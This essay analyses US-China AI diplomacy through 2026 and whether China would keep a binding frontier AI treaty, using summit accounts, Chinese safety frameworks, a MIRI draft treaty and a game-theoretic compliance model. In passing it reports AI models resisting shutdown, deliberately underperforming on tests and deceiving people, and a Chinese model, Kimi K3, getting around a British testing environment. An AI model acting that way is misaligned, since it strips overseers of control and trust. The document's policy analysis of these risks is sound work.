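A year later in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. The promise required little change from either side. The Biden administration had adopted a similar rule for American forces the month before, and China, which stores most of its warheads apart from their launchers, had little use for an automatic launch system. The promise could restrict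 China more if it prepares to launch on warning, because its leaders would then have only minutes to decide. Other governments would still struggle to check what software the Chinese command system runs.

US-China talks on AI resumed under Trump as part of a wider easing of tensions. By the time Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Washington had loosened some chip controls and Beijing had suspended controls on rare earths, according to DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first AI dialogue under Trump was expected before Xi's September visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, confirmed that the dialogue had taken place.

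After the visit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents would make good use of their AI dialogues and jointly prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Like a Cold War hotline, such a channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit either country's AI. It also depends on good relations. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend this channel too. Washington's commitment is also uncertain. Within a week of the announcement, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

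### Two accounts of Shenzhen

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, American officials described two understandings on AI, one of which concerned guardrails. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

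The other concerned the military. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes him applying the rule to "any military decisions" at one point and only to "major" operations at another. The difference is large, since a drone that picks its own targets could break the broader rule without breaking the narrower one.

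China's account is much less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it did not omit all agreements.

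Bessent's account is still believable, because Chinese diplomats had been calling for human control of weapons since at least February. Beijing may have considered the exchange too informal to record as an agreement, or may not have wanted American officials to define what it had promised. China interpreted even its written promises on missile exports narrowly, and it could more easily do the same with an oral understanding that only one side has described. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

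Trump did not offer China anything stronger. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation. Three days earlier, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

### China's proposals

China's Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The initiative supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added a call for a widely recognized safety framework. Neither document limits what developers may build.

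The World AI Cooperation Organization has a firmer legal basis. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. The other founders are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, Singapore was considering an invitation.

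Xinhua mentioned no ratifications and gave no date for the agreement's entry into force. It listed the aims as cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and did not mention limits or inspections. The United States, China's main rival, has not joined, so any limits the members agreed on would restrict China but not the leading American developers. That makes strict rules from this organization unlikely under either reading.

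Xi was more specific the day after the signing. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. A government could introduce all of these at home without waiting for a treaty.

### China's refusals

China has become more reluctant to join declarations on military AI. In 2023 it endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*).

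Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña, said that weapons should always remain under human control and that China would not enter an AI arms race but would continue to bring AI into its armed forces. The reporter Jin Liang explained the refusal more bluntly in *Beijing Daily*. Jin wrote that the declaration's principles were vague and would probably preserve Western countries' lead, and that China was catching up fast and needed room to develop and deploy military AI. Jin also called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody can verify such rules. These are a journalist's reasons, not an official statement, but they come close to the realist model and to China's old complaint about the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

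In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for pacing AI development. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (quoted in Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The essay also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, so Beijing had reason to dislike it whatever it thought of slowing down. Nobody had offered China a deal in which American companies would slow down too. The rebuke is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to equal limits.

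### Official warnings about AI

Since 2024, Chinese regulators have written about the risk of humans losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the idea through successive safety frameworks, which guide developers but are not laws. The September 2024 framework said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

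The third edition (September 2026) covers *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the edition discusses whether this could outpace human control, and covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly on tests. MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, chose its examples to show that China would cooperate.

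Guidelines that China's cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026 require developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behavior. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over what an agent does, and developers may hire outside assessors. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

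State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September had a different emphasis. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. He also warned that American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Fear of foreign hackers and domestic unrest gives China a reason to control AI at home and strengthen its cyber defenses, but not obviously a reason to accept a cap on its own models.

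The strongest warning appeared in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, just before the Shenzhen summit. The essay described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's judgment that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. But he adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down.

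### Conviction or positioning

China's government addressed some of these warnings to domestic readers, which supports the view that it believes them. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little need to describe the danger in technical guidance for its own companies or in a journal for party members. The warnings also became more detailed with each edition of the framework. The belief could have formed without foreign influence, because a party that places great value on political control has its own reasons to fear a technology that might escape its control.

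The first argument that the warnings are positioning is that no Chinese commitment so far has stopped a leading developer from training a more capable model. Zhipu, one of those developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what the regulators worry about. China has also gained an organization in Shanghai and an image as the more responsible power while Trump rejects regulation. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators explained Washington's interest in the September talks as fear of losing the AI race. On that view, China has little need to make concessions.

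Much of this evidence fits both explanations, because leaders can believe that AI is dangerous without accepting a norm of restraint. Chinese leaders could fear losing control of AI and still think that falling behind the United States is worse. American leaders could make the same calculation. The warnings are therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but poor evidence that they would accept limits.

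China's record on AI best fits the predictions made in advance under the status reading. China has hosted meetings and joined declarations that bring it approval, but it has not restricted its leading developers in ways that require real sacrifice. The instrumental reading fits nearly as well, since everything China accepted required little sacrifice. China's response to incidents involving its own models could provide better evidence. In August 2026, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment. If Chinese regulators delayed a profitable model after an incident like this, without foreign pressure, that would be evidence of conviction.

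### An AI safety community

China has AI specialists who in some ways resemble the arms control experts of the 1980s and 1990s. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. University centers also work on relations with Washington. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, hosts a text warning that a rival could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Fudan CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the May summit made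 discussion of AI more pragmatic.

In Johnston's account, Chinese diplomats learned arms control by negotiating it, but these experts formed their views differently. Zeng signed a call to pause large AI experiments in March 2023, before the Bletchley summit and almost two years before the association existed, so intergovernmental institutions did not persuade him, though international scientific debate may have. Beijing may also have picked people who already held such views, which is the selection problem Checkel describes.

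The experts' influence on policy is uncertain. Arms control specialists gained theirs through years of talks in Geneva, but AI has had no comparable negotiation, only the beginnings of a dialogue. The experts' most likely route to influence is through domestic regulation, and the frameworks include many of their concerns. The experts may have persuaded the regulators, or the regulators may have copied the vocabulary of international AI safety research, as Johnston's concept of mimicking would predict.

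They also face different opponents. The army and the weapons laboratories resisted arms control, while AI limits would fall on commercial companies that the government wants to succeed. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect systems as capable as people but not yet ones far beyond them, so their leaders may see less reason for a cap than Yao or Zeng does. The nuclear buildup is a further warning, since Chinese leaders may have decided on it without the arms control specialists. If Beijing enters serious negotiations on frontier AI, it will need people who understand the technical terms. Whether it sends these scientists or officials who answer to the Ministry of State Security would be an early sign of what it wants.

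## What binding frontier AI limits would cost and offer China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from researchers at MIRI, shows what a cap on frontier AI might require of China. Its fifteen articles are written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Companies could keep using their existing models but could retrain them only lightly.

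Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities open to inspectors. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and AI chips.

Under the cap, the Chinese company DeepSeek could not legally train its V3 model again, because the original training used about three times the computation allowed. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave a margin, since developers get more out of the same amount of computation every year. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

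### The costs compared with past limits

The table sets the draft beside two treaties that China signed and one limit that it has refused.

| Term | Nuclear test ban | Chemical Weapons Convention | Equal warhead cap (refused) | Cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value forgone | Almost none | Small, and membership protected trade | None | Large, and spread across the economy |
| Military value forgone | New warhead designs | Little for a nuclear power | Confidence in retaliation | Unknown, possibly decisive |
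| Relative position | Favored the countries with most test data | Same rules for all | Riskier for the smaller arsenal | Keeps the American lead but may stop it growing |
| Detection lag | Short for large tests, years for tiny ones | Short at declared plants | Short for silos, long for stored warheads | Short at large data centers, possibly endless for small clusters |
| Time needed to resume | Months or more | Months | Years | Hours or days, if the chips survive |
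| Inspection | Sensors, and no site visits yet | About 33 industry visits a year | Visits to nuclear bases | Inspectors stationed at data centers, with access to code and data |
| Whom Beijing must control | State laboratories | Over a thousand chemical plants | The army | AI companies, cloud providers and local governments |

Beijing would give up far more economic value than in any earlier treaty. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. But China would lose only part of AI's value, because the draft leaves current models in use and encourages specialized AI for fields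 such as medicine and robotics.

The military loss is harder to estimate. Chinese weapons scientists knew roughly what they could learn from another nuclear test, but nobody knows how much a far more capable model would help with cyberattack, intelligence or weapons design. Planners who can't rule out a decisive advantage will be reluctant to give up the chance of one.

A freeze could lock in the American lead or stop it from growing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues list giving up that lead as a drawback of their treaty. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports the opposite fear among Chinese experts, who think Americans on both sides of the debate about slowing down want to contain China and stay dominant.

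Which fear is justified depends on what would happen without a freeze. If Chinese developers are catching up, a freeze would stop them from drawing level. But a freeze would be a good deal for China if its seven-month lag would otherwise become too large to close, whether because of chip controls or because AI systems help to build better AI systems. The limits on chip research make the deal worse for China, because its chipmakers trail Taiwan's and might have to stop trying to catch up.

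Daily inspection would also be more intrusive than anything China accepted for its chemical industry. Before any run above the lower threshold, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Foreign auditors could work inside some companies, and American officials could interview Chinese researchers. The treaty also depends on foreign intelligence, which China tried to exclude as grounds for an inspection in the test ban talks.

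Yet the draft would protect China well against surprise searches. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, whose only founding members are the United States and China, so Beijing could block any inspection in China. To block one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would need the votes of three quarters of a 41-member council. Washington would have the same veto as Beijing, so challenge inspections would work mainly against third countries.

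In return for that veto, China would have to agree to a clause on "protective actions". As a last resort, a party with "credible evidence" of a secret project could sabotage or bomb the data centers involved, and the Council would review the attack only afterward. After the *Yinhe* search, Chinese officials would find it very hard to accept attacks based on American intelligence.

### Firms and local governments

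Beijing can stop a large company quickly when top leaders want to. In 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them.

Routine enforcement far from the capital is weaker. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local factories. They changed their conduct only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

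AI gives local officials similar motives, because data centers bring investment and prestige. The national AI company iFlytek is based in Anhui province, and Guizhou has attracted cloud computing centers. A local government might help a favored company hide a cluster or delay an inspection. China would then be violating the limits even though its leaders had not decided to cheat, and they might not find out before the U.S. government did.

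Large training runs are easier to control, since they require a big data center and only a small number of companies can carry them out. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent: its domestic regulators work alongside international inspectors and have a fairly good record. A violation at a major data center would therefore be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than one involving a few dozen chips in a provincial warehouse.

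### What China would gain

A mutual halt would protect China from accidents in American laboratories, which caution at home cannot do. It would also limit AI development by China's main rival, with Chinese inspectors on site to verify compliance. The draft would give China a kind of control over an American industry that no treaty has given it before. An American company could not start a training run above the lower threshold until a Chinese official had approved it in writing.

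Relief from chip controls would also benefit China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have used data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models. The rule also requires data centers worldwide to get a US license before selling large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Beijing condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures.

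A cap would make this relief less valuable because China couldn't use the extra chips for large training runs, though Chinese companies could still use them to serve existing models to more customers. Scher and colleagues aim export controls mainly at countries outside their proposed treaty, which implies better access for members. But Washington issued the November rule just as Trump left to meet Xi, and it could withdraw any relief just as abruptly. China would therefore have reason to want the relief written into the treaty.

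China would also gain status, because it would appoint the head of the treaty's technical body jointly with the United States and could veto that body's decisions. But a council of two would be hard to reconcile with China's calls for sovereign equality and for the United Nations to lead on AI. Beijing would have to explain to developing countries why it had agreed to govern the technology with Washington alone.

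### What inspectors could detect

Satellites can spot the largest data centers by their size, heat and power lines. But 100,000 H100s running at full speed would pass the draft's cap in less than three hours, so inspectors would need to know where the chips are before a violation starts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Inspectors could start counting chips at known sites immediately, but most of the technical methods need years of research.

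China would enter an agreement with a large stock of chips that no seller has reported. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country by late 2025. If Beijing left 1,000 of them undeclared, 1 percent of the lower figure, those chips could reach the cap in 12 days.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check what declared chips are doing and whether anyone is hiding others:

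- security features built into the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- programs for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They expect that a determined government could get around the three technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could be ready much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would take an enormous personal risk. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, but they would first have to leave the country.

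Limits on research would be the hardest to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, one of them DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. The computation needed for a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could do in 81 days what once took them two years, and the treaty does not require anyone to declare a cluster that small.

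However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to find. Criminal penalties would also discourage most researchers. Scher guesses that the penalties could cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

### AI values in the compliance condition

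In the model of restraint used for past treaties, a state keeps its word if d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). T is the state's payoff from hidden cheating, R its payoff from mutual restraint, and P its payoff from having no agreement. L is the number of periods it takes to detect cheating, and d is the weight the state gives the next period relative to the current one. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the state keeps its word even when detection takes six periods.

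A secret lead in AI could be worth much more, so suppose that T is 10. As before, the numbers only illustrate how the model works. The condition becomes

**0.9^L ≥ (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 0.78.**

If cheating is detected after two periods, the left side of the inequality is 0.81 and China does better by complying. A third period lowers it to 0.73, which makes cheating the better choice. If a period lasts three months, China would keep the treaty if it expected detection within six months and cheat if it expected detection to take nine. The alleged nuclear test at Lop Nur drew no public accusation for more than five years.

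An internalized norm makes cheating less attractive by an amount s. If s is 3, the right side falls to 4/6, or 0.67, and restraint can last through a lag of three periods, only one more than without the norm. When T was 5, an s of 1 raised the longest such lag from six periods to ten, so a norm of a given strength has less effect as the temptation grows.

Easing chip export controls could achieve as much as this norm. If access to American chips is worth 1 per period and a cheater keeps it until caught, R rises to 4 and T to 11. The right side is then 0.7, and restraint again survives three periods. A negotiator could offer this reward without knowing what Chinese officials believe.

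So far the model assumes that a cheater falls back to P after discovery. AI may be different, because a country could keep the model it had secretly trained and use it to build better ones. Let W be the value of that lead in each later period. Restraint then pays only if

**R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + W·d^L.**

The right side is a weighted average of T and W. If W is at least as large as R and T exceeds W, the average exceeds R for every d below 1, so even a more patient government would cheat. Only an internal cost could then sustain restraint. If W equals R, that cost must be at least T − R, which is 7 in this example.

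Other governments could try to lower W, the cheater's payoff after discovery, by destroying what it had built. If the threat of attack lowered W from 1 to −3, restraint would hold even with a lag of five periods before discovery. But the draft's precedents for such attacks are Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. China has them, so it could doubt that anyone would bomb its data centers.

### Leaving the agreement

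Scher and colleagues would make exit slow and painful by requiring a country to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. They found no close precedent for such a clause. The clause would keep W low for a country that left openly, but China would risk losing its chip industry if it ever needed to leave.

Finke proposes a milder, five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. If the members could not agree on the organization's conditions for doing so, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large AI data center took to build. Finke assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so the main reason to comply would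 be reputation.

That reason weakens as a fixed end date approaches. If violations take six months to discover, any that begin in the last six months will be found only after the agreement expires. Each side could foresee this and start violating the agreement earlier. Finke recognizes the related problem that companies expecting the limits to lapse would spend the final period preparing to expand.

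China would also have to consider that the United States might withdraw, as it did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties. Four months after it gave notice, both countries would be free to train again, and the United States would restart with better models and easier access to advanced chips. Easy withdrawal terms would therefore reassure China that it could leave a bad agreement, but they would also make it more vulnerable to an American withdrawal.

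### The skeptics' case and China's own reasons

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank, supports talking to Beijing but opposes signing any agreement. It cites Japan, which left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built freely after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it. On this view, an AI agreement would invite both withdrawal and secret cheating, because AI has no measurable quantity like a warship's tonnage and compliant research looks the same as forbidden research.

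The biological convention had no inspectors, so its failure is evidence against treaties without verification more than against treaties in general. Inspectors can count AI chips, so a treaty could limit them much as naval treaties limited tonnage. But better algorithms would let a country do more with the same number of chips, and R Street doubts that one kind of research can be told from another, which is consistent with what Scher found. If a country openly left the treaty, companies that still had their chips could resume training within days, whereas navies needed years to build new ships. This speed would help the remaining countries respond, unless the one that left already had a decisive lead.

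The opposing case is that China would comply for its own sake. Even without any norm, the Communist Party's fear of losing control of AI could remove the temptation to cheat. If Chinese leaders saw a 10 percent chance per period that a secret project would cause a loss worth 70, the expected loss would be 7. That would cut T, the payoff from cheating, from 10 to 3, which is no better than restraint, and the detection lag would no longer matter.

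For this to work, the leaders would have to fear their own project as much as an American one. Some Chinese developers seem relaxed about self-improving AI, the prospect that worries regulators most. Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. Leaders might also decide that a secret project under party supervision was safer than trusting Washington to keep its word. China's dependence on foreign chips now gives it a further reason to cooperate, but that dependence will weaken if its own chip industry catches up.

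### Three designs

A treaty could require much less than a training cap. For example, it could turn the channel that China and the United States announced in September 2026 into a legal obligation to disclose serious AI accidents. Chinese leaders would risk embarrassment and the exposure of some secrets, but they would not have to slow any developer. Other governments could check whether an incident had been reported only if they had learned about it independently.

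A ban on AI control of nuclear use would make the 2024 Biden–Xi statement binding. Like the statement, the ban would restrict China mainly if China came to rely on launching missiles on warning. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the statement the most significant result of the two countries' AI talks up to then and suggests a formal dialogue on military AI as the next step.

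The predictions for a training cap assume the terms of the MIRI draft.

| Design and moment | If compliance is instrumental | If officials have internalized the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting:** signature | China signs, and wants each government to decide what counts as serious | It signs, and supports a clear definition and a deadline |
| Under inspection | It reports what others already know, and stops when relations sour | It reports embarrassing accidents nobody else has noticed, even during a dispute over Taiwan |
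| Breakthrough near | It classifies accidents in its leading project as state secrets | It warns others, although this reveals its progress |
| **Nuclear ban:** signature | It signs, without inspection of its command system | It signs, and offers to explain its launch procedures |
| Under inspection | It refuses access and repeats its pledge | It still guards secrets, but demonstrates where humans decide |
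| Breakthrough near | It automates warning and targeting, and leaves a human only seconds to approve | It keeps time for human judgment, and protects its missiles in other ways |
| **Training cap:** signature | It refuses while it is catching up, and signs if it is falling behind or gets chip relief | It accepts an equal cap while behind, if the inspections are equal too |
| Under inspection | It declares the data centers that satellites can see and hides some smuggled chips | It declares smuggled chips and punishes local officials who conceal them |
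| Breakthrough near | It starts a secret project, or gives notice and leaves | It keeps to the cap, and asks for inspections if it suspects the United States |

If China refused access to its nuclear command systems, that would reveal little about which reading is right, because a country with a small arsenal has good reasons for secrecy under either one. Refusing to sign a cap on AI training would also be ambiguous, since Chinese officials who believe in limits might still think it unfair to freeze an American lead.

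A training cap would produce better evidence soon after it took effect. China would have 120 days to register its chips, and American intelligence agencies would have their own estimate of how many had been smuggled into the country. If China declared very few smuggled chips, Washington would have grounds for suspicion before anyone had exceeded the cap. If China declared hundreds of thousands, it would be giving up chips it could have used in secret, when inspectors would have had little chance of finding them all.
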